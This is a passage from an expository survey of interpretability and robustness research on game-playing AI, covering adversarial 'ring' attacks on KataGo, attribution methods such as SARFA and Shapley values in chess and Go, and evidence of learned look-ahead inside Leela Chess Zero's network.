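The transformer also lost 2.5% of games, at 512 visits, to the original adversary, which had never played against it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution doesn't cause the weakness and that self-play is a more likely cause, because an agent that only plays itself may never explore such positions. This counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution, but not the part about too little data, since the transformer also learned from self-play. A transformer could in principle still learn a flawed step-by-step count, even though its design doesn't force it to.

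Mixed networks did better than purely convolutional ones here too. Ju and colleagues tested the two networks from their ladder experiment on 24 openings that already contained a ring, playing each opening 30 times against the original adversary. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.44% of games and the mixed one in 23.91%.

Ju and colleagues also had both networks predict who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error fell from 2.58 to 1.07, but a network that always answered 0, meaning "no idea", would score 1. So the mixed network seems to have stopped making confidently wrong predictions, on average, but not to have become reliable. They also didn't train a new adversary against it, which is the test that every repair by Tseng and colleagues failed.

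The work has increased the compute that attacks need but has not stopped them. Search helps the repaired networks more than it helped the original. The attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The May 2024 network is the latest that Tseng and colleagues attacked, and there seem to be no published results for newer ones. KataGo's recent support for transformers makes it hard to guess how well a new adversary would do.

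### Shin Jin-seo's win in 2026

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. The conditions strongly favoured Shin. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin received two handicap stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours of thinking time, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

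Shin lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points. In the second game, Shin chose a long, complicated opening sequence called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger to settle a large part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), in the Seoul newspaper 서울신문, reports that Shin won the deciding game by playing for territory and avoiding fights, finishing 11.5 points ahead.

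These wins appear unrelated to rings. A ring attack gives KataGo a big lead and then depends on a long fight to enclose and capture one group, while Shin protected a lead from the start. Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger was once a known weak point of Go programs, but developers have since added countermeasures, as a member of Wang's team mentioned in an online discussion with Wu. Shin's wins were close to ordinary strong play with a head start, whereas Pelrine, a far weaker player, could beat a KataGo bot even after giving it nine stones.

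### Errors found with exact solutions

Researchers can find KataGo's errors by comparing its moves with proven answers, as well as by using an adversary to win games against it. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) makes this comparison for the endgame, starting from 22 published puzzles in which White, to move, wins by half a point with perfect play. Safe stones divide most of the board into small independent areas, so an exact solver can work out each area separately and combine the results, even when the full solution is more than 60 moves long.

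A move counted as correct if it preserved the win. A strong KataGo network chose a correct move in 58.2% of the original puzzles without search and in 73.6% with 100 visits. On 126 easier positions, taken from perfect play of some of the puzzles, it chose correctly 98.3% of the time with 100 visits. When KataGo played these positions out against the solver, with 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8% of games.

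More search didn't always help. With the strong network, accuracy first rose as Husna and Müller increased the search to 102,400 visits, and then declined. In one puzzle, KataGo settled on a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. Its estimates were high for both winning and losing moves, so they gave the extra search little guidance. Many of the mistakes involved long corridors of empty points, where the moves have similar values and the network often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less.

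These mistakes are much smaller than the ones with rings. They typically lose a tiny amount and matter only because the puzzles leave a margin of half a point, whereas misjudging a ring can lose KataGo a game it was winning by a huge margin. The solver can prove that a particular move is wrong, but only in positions simple enough to solve. The adversary can search whole games on a full board, but it tends to settle on one kind of error it can exploit, and a human or a deeper search then has to establish where KataGo went wrong.

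The solver also showed that KataGo often picks a winning move that isn't the one that gains the most locally. In one set of 345 positions, the strong network always chose a winning move, but it chose the move with the largest local gain in only 72.8% of them. Like the Hex agent that was slow to finish games it was already winning, KataGo is trained mainly to win.

### Does KataGo know what a living group is?

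Go players learn early to judge whether a group is alive, meaning that the opponent can't capture it. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described the attack, and Wu and others debated whether it shows that KataGo lacks this concept. Its writer had expected any strong Go program to robustly learn concepts as basic as liberties and living groups. One commenter argued that KataGo had learned a concept extremely close to that of liberties but distinct from it. In this view, the two concepts agree in nearly all normal games, but an opponent can enlarge the difference until it decides the game.

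On the other hand, KataGo judges groups without large rings well enough to beat professionals. Its mistakes mostly involve a rare shape, and Wu points out that normal games contain almost no evidence that would distinguish the correct way of counting from the simpler one. On this view, KataGo has the concept, but with a bug. Its quick improvement after Wu added ring positions to the training suggests the bug can be fixed.

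The later repairs support the sceptics' view. Each repaired network failed again when the shape of the inner group or the ring changed in ways that humans find minor. If a single bug were responsible, training on some rings should have fixed the others. Tseng and colleagues go further and write that the programs "fail to represent" circular shapes. But their experiments measured wins and losses rather than activations, and a network could represent a ring and still evaluate it wrongly. A probe trained to detect rings could help settle whether the networks represent them.

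KataGo seems to have a concept of a living group that matches the human one on the groups that occur in normal games. Behavioural tests like those Lovering and colleagues built for Hex could miss its misjudgment of circular groups. KataGo could pass thousands of tests on ordinary groups, and a researcher would have no reason to include a large ring unless they already suspected that rings were a problem.

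## Which pieces explain a move: attribution in chess and Go

Attribution methods address why an agent played a particular move. Knowing whether the agent has a concept such as a living group doesn't explain that. Many of these methods need only the agent's outputs, so they also work on programs whose internals are hidden or that have no neural network.

### The trouble with removing a piece

The simplest attribution method scores each piece by how much the output changes when that piece is removed. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses a chess position to show why this can mislead. White moves a bishop to b6, where it attacks both Black's rook on a5 and queen on c7. The move works because White's knight on a4 protects the bishop. A good saliency map would highlight these pieces and little else.

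Two earlier methods highlight other pieces as well. One measures how far the value of the chosen move drops when a piece is removed. White's queen on d1 has nothing to do with the tactic, but removing it makes White's whole position much worse. The value of the bishop move therefore drops along with the value of every other move, which makes the queen look important.

The other method measures the change in the whole policy, or in the value of the position. Removing Black's pawn on c6 doesn't change the value of the move to b6, but it makes a different bishop move, to b4, much stronger. The policy shifts towards b4, so the pawn looks important.

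### SARFA: specific and relevant changes

Puri and colleagues designed a method called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to avoid both errors. It requires the agent's estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each move a in position s. Let â be the chosen move and s′ the position after the removal. SARFA first converts the values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

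The sum runs over all moves that are legal in both positions. *Specificity* is the drop in the chosen move's share:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If a removal lowers the value of every move equally, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero.

*Relevance* concerns the other moves. SARFA leaves out â, computes shares for the remaining moves in the same way, and calls them P_rem. It then compares these shares before and after the removal, using a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

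D = Σ P_rem(s′, a) × log( P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a) )

K = 1 / (1 + D)

K is 1 if the other moves keep their shares relative to each other, and it falls towards 0 as those shares change. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two numbers, which is low if either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose White has only three moves in the example position, with these invented values: 4 for bishop to b6, 0 for bishop to b4, and 2 for a quiet move. The move to b6 then has a share of 0.87. Removing the queen lowers all three values by 5, removing the pawn raises the value of the move to b4 from 0 to 5, and removing the knight lowers the value of the move to b6 from 4 to 0.

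| Piece removed | Drop in the value of the move to b6 | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White queen, d1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Black pawn, c6 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| White knight, a4 | 4 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.86 |

SARFA ranks the knight first and gives the queen a score of zero, whereas the drop in value alone would rank the queen above the knight. The pawn still appears on the map because the harmonic mean of two numbers can be almost twice the smaller one.

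The map also depends on which move it explains. In one position, Puri and colleagues computed maps for the three best moves. The pawn on g7 is highlighted only in the map for a queen move that protects it. In another position, White sacrifices the queen by capturing on h7. Black's king must take the queen, and a rook then gives checkmate on h5 while a bishop guards the escape square g6. The map highlights the queen, the rook and the bishop.

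### Puzzles, players and a Go position

To test the maps beyond selected examples, Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles that each have a single correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that matter for that move, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA's AUC for telling marked pieces from unmarked ones was 0.92, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The earlier methods did worse, and so did versions of SARFA that used only Δp or K, or combined them by an average, a geometric mean or a minimum. The AUC stayed at 0.92 after the researchers removed a random unimportant piece from each puzzle.

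Forty players rated between 1600 and 2000 then received fifteen puzzles. Each puzzle came with either no map or a map from one of three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Change in policy and value | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Drop in the chosen move's value | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

SARFA raised the success rate by almost 16 percentage points and saved about ten seconds per puzzle. Puri and colleagues write that the maps in the last row helped slightly compared with no map, but in their table, players who saw those maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players who saw no map.

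The study measures how well a map works as a hint. Each map starts from the agent's move, which in a puzzle is normally the solution, so highlighting the right pieces reveals part of the answer. Highlighting the wrong pieces misleads players, which would explain why they did worse with two of the methods than with no map. Neither result shows whether the map describes how the agent chose the move. The agent in the chess experiments was mostly Stockfish 10, which doesn't learn by reinforcement and computes its values through search. The maps might have agreed with the experts because the agent and the experts had found the same tactic.

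The evidence for Go is a single illustrated puzzle with MiniGo. Four white stones threaten three black ones in the top left corner, and MiniGo, playing Black, starts to surround the four. SARFA highlights the four white stones and the black stones near them. The policy-and-value method highlights almost every stone on the board, and the remaining method highlights only a few.

### Pieces that work together

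SARFA still removes one piece at a time, which Puri and colleagues list among its limits. If two rooks guard the same square, removing either one may change nothing, so both score zero even though the defence would fail if both were removed.

Shapley values, which Pálsson and Björnsson used to weigh Stockfish's concepts, avoid this problem. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, applies them to Stockfish 17.1, after converting its evaluation into White's probability of winning. A piece's score φ is the average amount it adds to that probability, over all the sets of other pieces it could join. The scores add up to the evaluation:

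White's winning probability = 0.5 + Σ φ

A board with only the two kings is a draw, so its value is 0.5. In one endgame, a white rook with room to move contributes 0.56, while a black rook hemmed in by pawns contributes only 0.32. The method can also be used to compare engines. In a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, Stockfish and Leela both evaluate the position as better for White, but a white rook matters much more than the black queen in Stockfish's evaluation and about as much in Leela's.

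The number of combinations doubles with each added piece, and Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings. The scores are also easy to misread because each is an average over many boards with fewer pieces. White wouldn't necessarily lose 56 percentage points if a rook with a score of 0.56 were removed from this position. Spinnato gives illustrative examples but did not test the maps on players.

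A Shapley value still assigns one number to each piece. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, assign numbers to sets of stones instead. They study KataGo's value network and take as its score v the log-odds that White wins. Let v(1, 2) be the score when stones 1 and 2 are on the board and the other stones under study are not. The interaction between two stones is

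I(1, 2) = v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)

and the interaction among three is

I(1, 2, 3) = v(1, 2, 3) − v(1, 2) − v(1, 3) − v(2, 3) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(none)

The general formula continues the pattern, with signs that alternate according to how many stones are missing.

In an invented example, stones 1 and 2 are white. The score v is 0 with neither stone, 0.3 with only stone 1, 0.2 with only stone 2 and 1.5 with both. Their interaction is 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.0, so they are worth 1.0 more together than separately. A black stone 3 then cuts between them, with v(3) = −0.1, v(1, 3) = 0.2, v(2, 3) = 0.1 and v(1, 2, 3) = 0.6. Stone 3 has no interaction with either white stone alone, but the interaction among all three is −0.8. The black stone cancels most of the benefit of the white stones' connection, which three separate stone scores couldn't express.

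These are AND interactions, which take effect only if every stone in the set is present. Zhou and colleagues add OR interactions, which take effect if at least one stone in the set is present, for example, when either of two stones would save a group. There are many ways to split the same scores between the two types, and the method uses the split with the smallest total effect.

### What professional players made of KataGo's stones

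Zhou and colleagues took positions from games that KataGo played against itself and selected five white and five black stones in each. The ten stones give 1,024 combinations, with the rest of the board held fixed.

Removing stones can leave one side with many more than the other. Real games have about equal numbers of white and black stones, so such boards were rare in KataGo's training. On these boards, KataGo's score levelled off instead of growing with the surplus, and this distortion appeared as large interactions among many stones at once. Zhou and colleagues corrected for it by subtracting an offset that depends on the surplus. After the correction, more than 90% of the interactions across 50 positions had only small effects.

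The AND interactions of *any* function algebraically add up to its exact output, so the match alone is not evidence about KataGo. The finding that few interactions are large is more informative about whether the network relies on a few shapes, although the method searches for the split that yields few large ones.

A position still has 100 to 250 notable interactions, too many to teach. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for small groups of stones, called coalitions, that recur in many interactions. A coalition gets a share of each interaction that contains all of its stones, equal to the fraction of the interaction's stones that are in the coalition. In the example above, the two white stones get 1.0 + ⅔ × (−0.8), or about 0.47. The researchers selected 50 coalitions with guidance from professional players, who then commented on examples from four games.

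Many scores made sense to the players. In one game, adding a white stone to a shape lowered White's score, and the players agreed that the stone was nearly wasted. In another, a white stone that protected four others scored higher than one that did little.

Other scores puzzled the players. In the fourth game, one coalition of four stones counted 1.34 in White's favour, but replacing one of the four with a different stone changed the score to −1.71. Zhou and colleagues hope such cases will reveal shapes humans haven't discovered. The scores may equally be artefacts of half-empty boards, and the study has no experiment that could distinguish the two explanations. The players, who were also co-authors, interpreted the scores after seeing them, so the cases that made sense are fairly weak evidence too.

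### Testing the methods in Breakthrough

Researchers can check a map in a simpler game by playing on from the altered position. *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2022) does this in Breakthrough, where each player has two rows of pawns and wins by getting one to the far side. Pawns move one square forward, straight or diagonally, and capture only diagonally. Boards with missing pawns are common in real games, so removing a pawn is less artificial than removing a stone in Go.

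They trained a small AlphaZero-style agent on a 5×6 board with 630,000 games of self-play and applied seven attribution methods to its value head. The agent then played against itself from 10,000 positions, once with the position unchanged and again without the pawn that a method had ranked highest or lowest. Pálsson's dissertation, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), reprints the study and gives the full results. In positions that the network rated as even, the player to move won 51% of the games when no pawn was removed.

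| Method | Wins without the top-ranked pawn | Wins without the bottom-ranked pawn |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 31% | 46% |
| LIME | 34% | 55% |
| Shapley sampling | 38% | 58% |
| DeepLIFT | 35% | 45% |
| Gradient SHAP | 36% | 54% |
| Integrated gradients | 38% | 43% |
| Gradient × input | 49% | 52% |

A good method should have a low number in the first column and a high one in the second. Shapley sampling and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many altered boards, did best overall. The basic gradient method hardly distinguished a vital pawn from a useless one.

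Single removal was the best at finding the most important pawn, perhaps because the test also consists of removing a pawn, but it was much worse at ranking the others. When Pálsson and Björnsson removed pawns one after another, starting with those each method ranked least important, LIME and Shapley sampling preserved the player's winning chances the longest, while single removal and the basic gradient method did notably worse. Single removal also gave little weight to a pawn that won the game four half-moves later. The better methods test pawns in combination, which matters because pawns advance by supporting each other.

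In *Check Mate*, Mücke and Pfahler (2022) used the rules of chess to work out which pieces an attribution method should highlight. They trained a network that sorted positions into checkmate, check and no check with 99% accuracy. For each checkmate, a program listed the pieces whose removal would undo the mate. In one example, four gradient-based maps clearly showed the king and the attacking queen but largely missed two pawns, one blocking the king's escape and one guarding a square it could have fled to. Mücke and Pfahler suggest that the methods pick up the obvious association between a nearby queen and mate but not the subtler rules.

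Their table suggests that the gradient methods are also part of the problem. For checkmate, removing pieces one at a time gave maps that correlated almost perfectly with the correct answers, at a distance of 0.05, compared with 0.30 for integrated gradients and 0.53 for plain gradients. This is partly expected, because the answers were defined by removal, but it still indicates that the network had learned what the pawns do. For positions without check, none of the methods came close to the program's answer, a map of all the squares the opponent controls. But a position can have several valid explanations, and the network may have used a different one.

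### How far to trust a map

Removing pieces creates positions that an agent would rarely or never meet. Its output there may be a poor guide to the position on the board, as KataGo's distorted scores on lopsided boards illustrate. In chess, removing some combinations of pieces even produces illegal positions. Spinnato tries to repair these by giving the move to the other side, and otherwise counts them as draws. No engine can evaluate a board without a king, so the king never gets a score, even when a king move is the best one. The thesis *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* can score the king because it moves a piece to another square instead of removing it. Its method matched the best existing ones on 102 puzzles. Most of these methods do not score empty squares, although an open file or a vacant point can be the whole reason for a move.

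A saliency map can also look convincing without reflecting what the agent computes. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that researchers had based on such maps, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues tested three such claims on agents for Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball in behind it. Maps light up around the gap, which suggests the agent has learned to aim there. But when they shifted the wall and its gap sideways, the bright area didn't reliably move too. In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Tampering with the score made the agent play worse, by widely varying amounts, yet the maps barely changed. Atrey and colleagues also found no meaningful link between how close an enemy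 was and how brightly the maps highlighted it.

These agents see pixels, and most of the maps were made by blurring or altering pixels in ways that never occur in the game. Removing a chess piece at least produces another position, so board-game maps are probably somewhat more trustworthy. But removing a piece changes many things at once, including which squares are open and which pieces are protected. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating a falsifiable claim, then changing the game to test it. In Go, a researcher could rotate the board and check whether the highlighted stones rotate too. Activation patching goes further by intervening inside the network.

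People seem to be poor at judging when to distrust a saliency map. Pálsson describes an experiment on image classifiers in which participants used saliency maps to judge which concept had mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, although they felt very confident.

Finally, a map shows only the current board, but the reason for a move often lies several moves ahead. A map of the network alone may explain a move that the search then rejects. If the map is based on an engine's final scores, as with Stockfish, it reflects the search but leaves out the line of play that justified those scores. In the queen sacrifice on h7, a reader who sees the rook and bishop highlighted still has to find the mate.

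The motifs that Press and Golubev use to explain moves partly avoid this problem, because they describe positions that Stockfish reaches by playing on for at least six half-moves. Fifteen titled players compared explanations that language models built from these motifs with explanations the same models gave when asked directly, and preferred the motif-based ones in 60% of 232 choices. With the margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 71%, so the preference could be due to chance. When two players judged the same pair of explanations, they agreed only 63% of the time.

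## Leela Chess Zero: look-ahead inside a network

Chess players explain a sacrifice by listing the moves that follow it. For an engine with search, those moves can be read from its search tree, but a network that chooses a move in a single pass has no tree. The network may still work out some of the later moves internally, which researchers call look-ahead, or it may have learned from millions of positions which arrangements of pieces usually make a sacrifice work. The mate-threat probes in AlphaZero suggested look-ahead but measured only correlation.

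Leela Chess Zero's policy network is a good place to look for learned look-ahead because it plays so well without search. An account on the chess site Lichess that uses only this network has reached ratings above 2600, below the best humans but far above most amateurs. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used probes and interventions to test whether the network's choice of move depends on later moves.

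### One list of activations per square

The version they studied is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. Its developers trained it to predict the search results of an earlier Leela network, the same kind of target that AlphaZero's policy head learns from. In every layer, the network represents each of the 64 squares by its own list of 768 activations.

A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part updates each square's list separately. The attention part moves information between squares through 24 components called heads. Leaving out some rescaling, a head updates square i like this:

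new list for i = old list for i + Σ A(i, j) × (message from square j)

The sum runs over all 64 squares, so a head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention entries A(i, j). If A(g6, h4) is large, the head copies a lot of information from h4 to g6.

The policy head scores a move using the final lists of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (its target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network stores future moves in a similar way, on the squares those moves involve, which gave them specific squares to examine.

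### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

In one of their puzzles, White's only winning move is a knight sacrifice on g6, which gives check to the king on h8. Black must capture the knight with the pawn from h7. That opens the file in front of the king, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. Counting each player's turn as one move, the rook move is the third.

The network doesn't need look-ahead for every position, so the researchers selected puzzles where it was likely to help. They began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 weights, gave any of the player's moves in that line a probability above 10%. They also required the large network to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the small one to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the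 line was more or less forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

This selection favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the original set. Most of the effects below are weaker in the other 17%. The selection also can't rule out patterns that are merely too complicated for a small network to learn.

### Activation patching, square by square

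What activation patching can reveal depends on the altered position. If that position is very different from the original, almost every activation changes and the result says little about look-ahead. If the change is too obvious, such as a new pawn attacking g6, a simple rule about attacked squares could explain the result. Jenner and colleagues therefore used the small network again, this time to find subtle changes:

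1. Generate a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square.
2. Keep those that lower the large network's probability for the right move below 10% but barely affect the small network's log-odds for it.
3. Discard those that make the position much better for the player, since some other move may simply have become stronger.
4. Use the board that changes the small network's move probabilities least.

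They then patched one square at a time after each layer and measured how much the log-odds of the right move fell. With 64 squares and 15 layers, a complete map of one puzzle takes 960 patched runs.

In the example, the two boards differ only on h6. In early layers, overwriting h6 has the largest effect, as expected. In late layers, the largest effect comes from overwriting g6, where the policy head reads the knight move. Unexpectedly, h4 becomes important in the middle layers, even though the rook can't deliver mate there until two moves later and h4 is identical on both boards.

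Across the puzzles, overwriting the third move's target square after layer 10 lowers the log-odds of the right first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the first move's target and the altered square. These effects averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

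The second move's target square has no such effect when it differs from the first move's. The opponent's reply may be too obvious to matter, or hiding the best reply may not make the first move look worse, but Jenner and colleagues don't know which. Patching also can't detect information that is the same in both runs, so if the reply doesn't change between the two boards, overwriting its square would have little effect even if the network had computed the reply.

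### Heads that carry information between moves

If the network computes the rook move on h4, the result has to reach g6 to affect the decision about the knight. The researchers patched the output of one attention head at a time, and L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention entries was the one carrying information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

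The researchers set this single attention entry to zero and left the rest of the network unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log-odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. The effect was smaller in most puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect than zeroing this one. An effect this large from one entry is remarkable because the network has about 1.5 million of them.

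Other heads seem to work out what a future move would achieve. Out of 360 heads, the researchers identified 22 whose attention follows knight moves, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. They then took the heads for the piece making the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of that move's target square. In the example, this would stop the rook heads from carrying information from h4 to the squares a rook there would attack. The researchers left the connection to d4 open so the network could still consider the rook move itself.

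This test used only puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move. In 60% of them, the log-odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

### Reading the third move from the activations

The probe copies the way L12H12 compares squares. Given the first move's target square, here g6, it computes a score for every square y:

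score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(g6)) + c

where h(y) is the list of activations on square y, U and V are tables of numbers that the probe learns, and c is a learned constant. The square with the highest score is the probe's guess for the third move's target. A second probe of the same form starts from that square and looks for the one the piece comes from. In the example, the correct answers are h4 and d4.

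Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights. The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that the network solves and where the line is largely forced. In an ordinary position, the best move two turns ahead often depends on a reply that nobody can predict.

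Each line of evidence is incomplete by itself. Patching shows that something on h4 matters but not what it is. The probe shows that the activations contain the third move but not that the network uses it. Zeroing the attention entry shows that information travels from h4 to g6, but that information might not be about the rook move. The three results are more convincing together because the third move is readable on the square that patching found to be important, and a head carries information from there to the first move's square. The order of the layers also fits, since the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's square becomes more important after layer 12.

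However, all three tests use the same puzzles and network, so they could share a bias. They also don't show how the network finds the third move.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Probes still predicted the seventh move's target better than probes on a random network, but with low accuracy.

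Cruz also sorted the puzzles by where the moves land. The knight puzzle belongs to the set 112, because the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on another. L12H12 was more important in this set than in any other set of three-move puzzles. In the sets 122 and 123, no single head had a strong effect. The sets of five-move puzzles also differ in how much the fifth move's square matters:

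| Set | Where the moves land | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | both replies land where the player has just moved | strong |
| 11234 | only the first reply does | moderate |
| 11233 | the fifth move lands where the opponent has just moved | hardly any |

The same rule seems to apply throughout the line. A future move matters most when it comes right after the opponent has captured on the square the player just moved to. The head L12H12 also follows this rule, and in some puzzles it carries information back from the fifth move. It matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more when it doesn't.

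In an online post about the original study, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner distinguishes look-ahead from search. Following one promising line counts as look-ahead, but search requires comparing several. Cruz tested whether the network makes such comparisons, using 609 puzzles with two good lines where it gave each first move about half the probability. Overwriting the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move.

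Cruz concludes that the network considers both lines. That seems right, but the network may not compare them. When two moves share nearly all the probability, anything that lowers one move's probability raises the other's. The network could process each line separately, and the comparison might happen only when the policy head converts scores into probabilities.

### Solutions that disappear in the last layer

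Sandmann and colleagues found that the same network often doesn't play the right line even when it computes it. They examined the network with the logit lens, which had earlier been tried on Leela Zero in Go. The chess network rescales its activations after each addition, so activations from a middle layer aren't in the form the policy head requires. To adjust for this, they ran the remaining layers with all additions set to zero but kept the rescaling.

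The resulting policies improve in three phases. In their tournament, the ratings rose from 351 for the policy read from the input to 993 after layer 5, then only to 1,117 after layer 11. They then jumped to 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. A middle layer's ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking, so the later layers reorder the moves rather than gradually strengthen an early preference. The late jump begins in the layer that contains L12H12, so that head may contribute to it, though the layer has many other heads too.

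A middle layer solves some puzzles that the full network does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using almost the same selection rules as the original study, they found 8,648, compared with 23,601 that the full network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. The right move is a sacrifice or leads to one in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the full network plays a quiet move instead.

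A middle layer could have found these moves by luck. Earlier layers lean towards checks and captures, and a layer that always likes a bold move will "solve" many sacrifice puzzles. To check, Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles:

- Patching again showed large effects on the third move's target square in the middle and late layers.
- Zeroing the single entry in L12H12 again lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.
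- A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than on solved puzzles, but the pattern was the same. In 63.4% of cases, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention part, so the feed-forward part that follows must have changed the choice. This is hard to explain as a lucky guess in an early layer.

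The proposed cause is a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions but works against the network in the unusual ones where a sacrifice wins. When the researchers weakened the network's sensitivity to the opponent's threats at layer 13, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved before, where the lens had found no solution that could have been suppressed. Part of the improvement must therefore come from making the network play more boldly in puzzles that reward boldness, so not all of the 71.7% can count as recovered calculation.

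In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the right move higher than the position after the move the policy head chose. Training doesn't seem to reward the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search that generates training targets on each forgotten puzzle, and on average it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the policy before the last layer had a lower training loss against this target than the final policy.

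Such positions probably never came up in training, so the final layer may apply an adjustment that helps on average but hurts here. The full engine's behavior is consistent with this. With enough search it finds the forgotten solutions, but it needs more search when guided by the final layer than by the layer before it. On puzzles the network already solves, the final layer makes the search more efficient.

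The forgotten puzzles also occur in other Leela networks, but the interventions were done on only one. How the network implements its preference for safety is unknown.

### Splitting the whole computation into features

Looking at one square or one head at a time can miss information that is spread over many. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* tries to break down the complete computation of BT4, a stronger Leela transformer. It replaces the feed-forward parts with transcoders. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so its features describe what the layer computes:

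z = Top-30(W x + b)

ŷ = D z + d

Here x is the input for one square, and z is a list of 16,384 features. The transcoder keeps only the 30 largest. W and D are learned tables, b and d are learned constants, and ŷ approximates the layer's real output. A similar method, Lorsa, splits the attention parts into features and records which square supplied the information for each.

To explain a move, the researchers remove the active features one at a time and measure how much the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features, 200 in their main example. They then remove each of these and see which later features weaken. These effects form the links of a network diagram called a reasoning pathway.

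The pathway for the knight sacrifice on g6 involves the same two squares that the earlier experiments found, g6 and h4, although the method and the Leela network are different. The features on g6 represent the h7 pawn's ability to capture there, and a group of features on h4 represents the rook's attack. A feature in the last layer then brings information about that attack to g6. This comparison covers only one hand-picked puzzle.

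The main example is a mate in one that BT4 misses. White's queen can capture the pawn on h7 with checkmate, supported by a bishop on d3. The network gives this move only 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture with 35.8%. Several interventions changed the probability of the mating move:

| Intervention | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block three features from carrying the bishop's influence to h7 | 23.4% |
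| Make h7 appear to be defended by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Remove White's pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |
| Remove the feature that detects the g2 pawn | 90.6% |

The first two interventions make sense in chess terms. The last two are odd, because the pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the mate. The proposed explanation is that the pawn makes White's queen look protected, which makes the network less likely to move the queen. But directly suppressing the feature related to the queen's protection raised the probability of the mating move by only 3.6 percentage points, so most of the jump to 90.6% remains unexplained.

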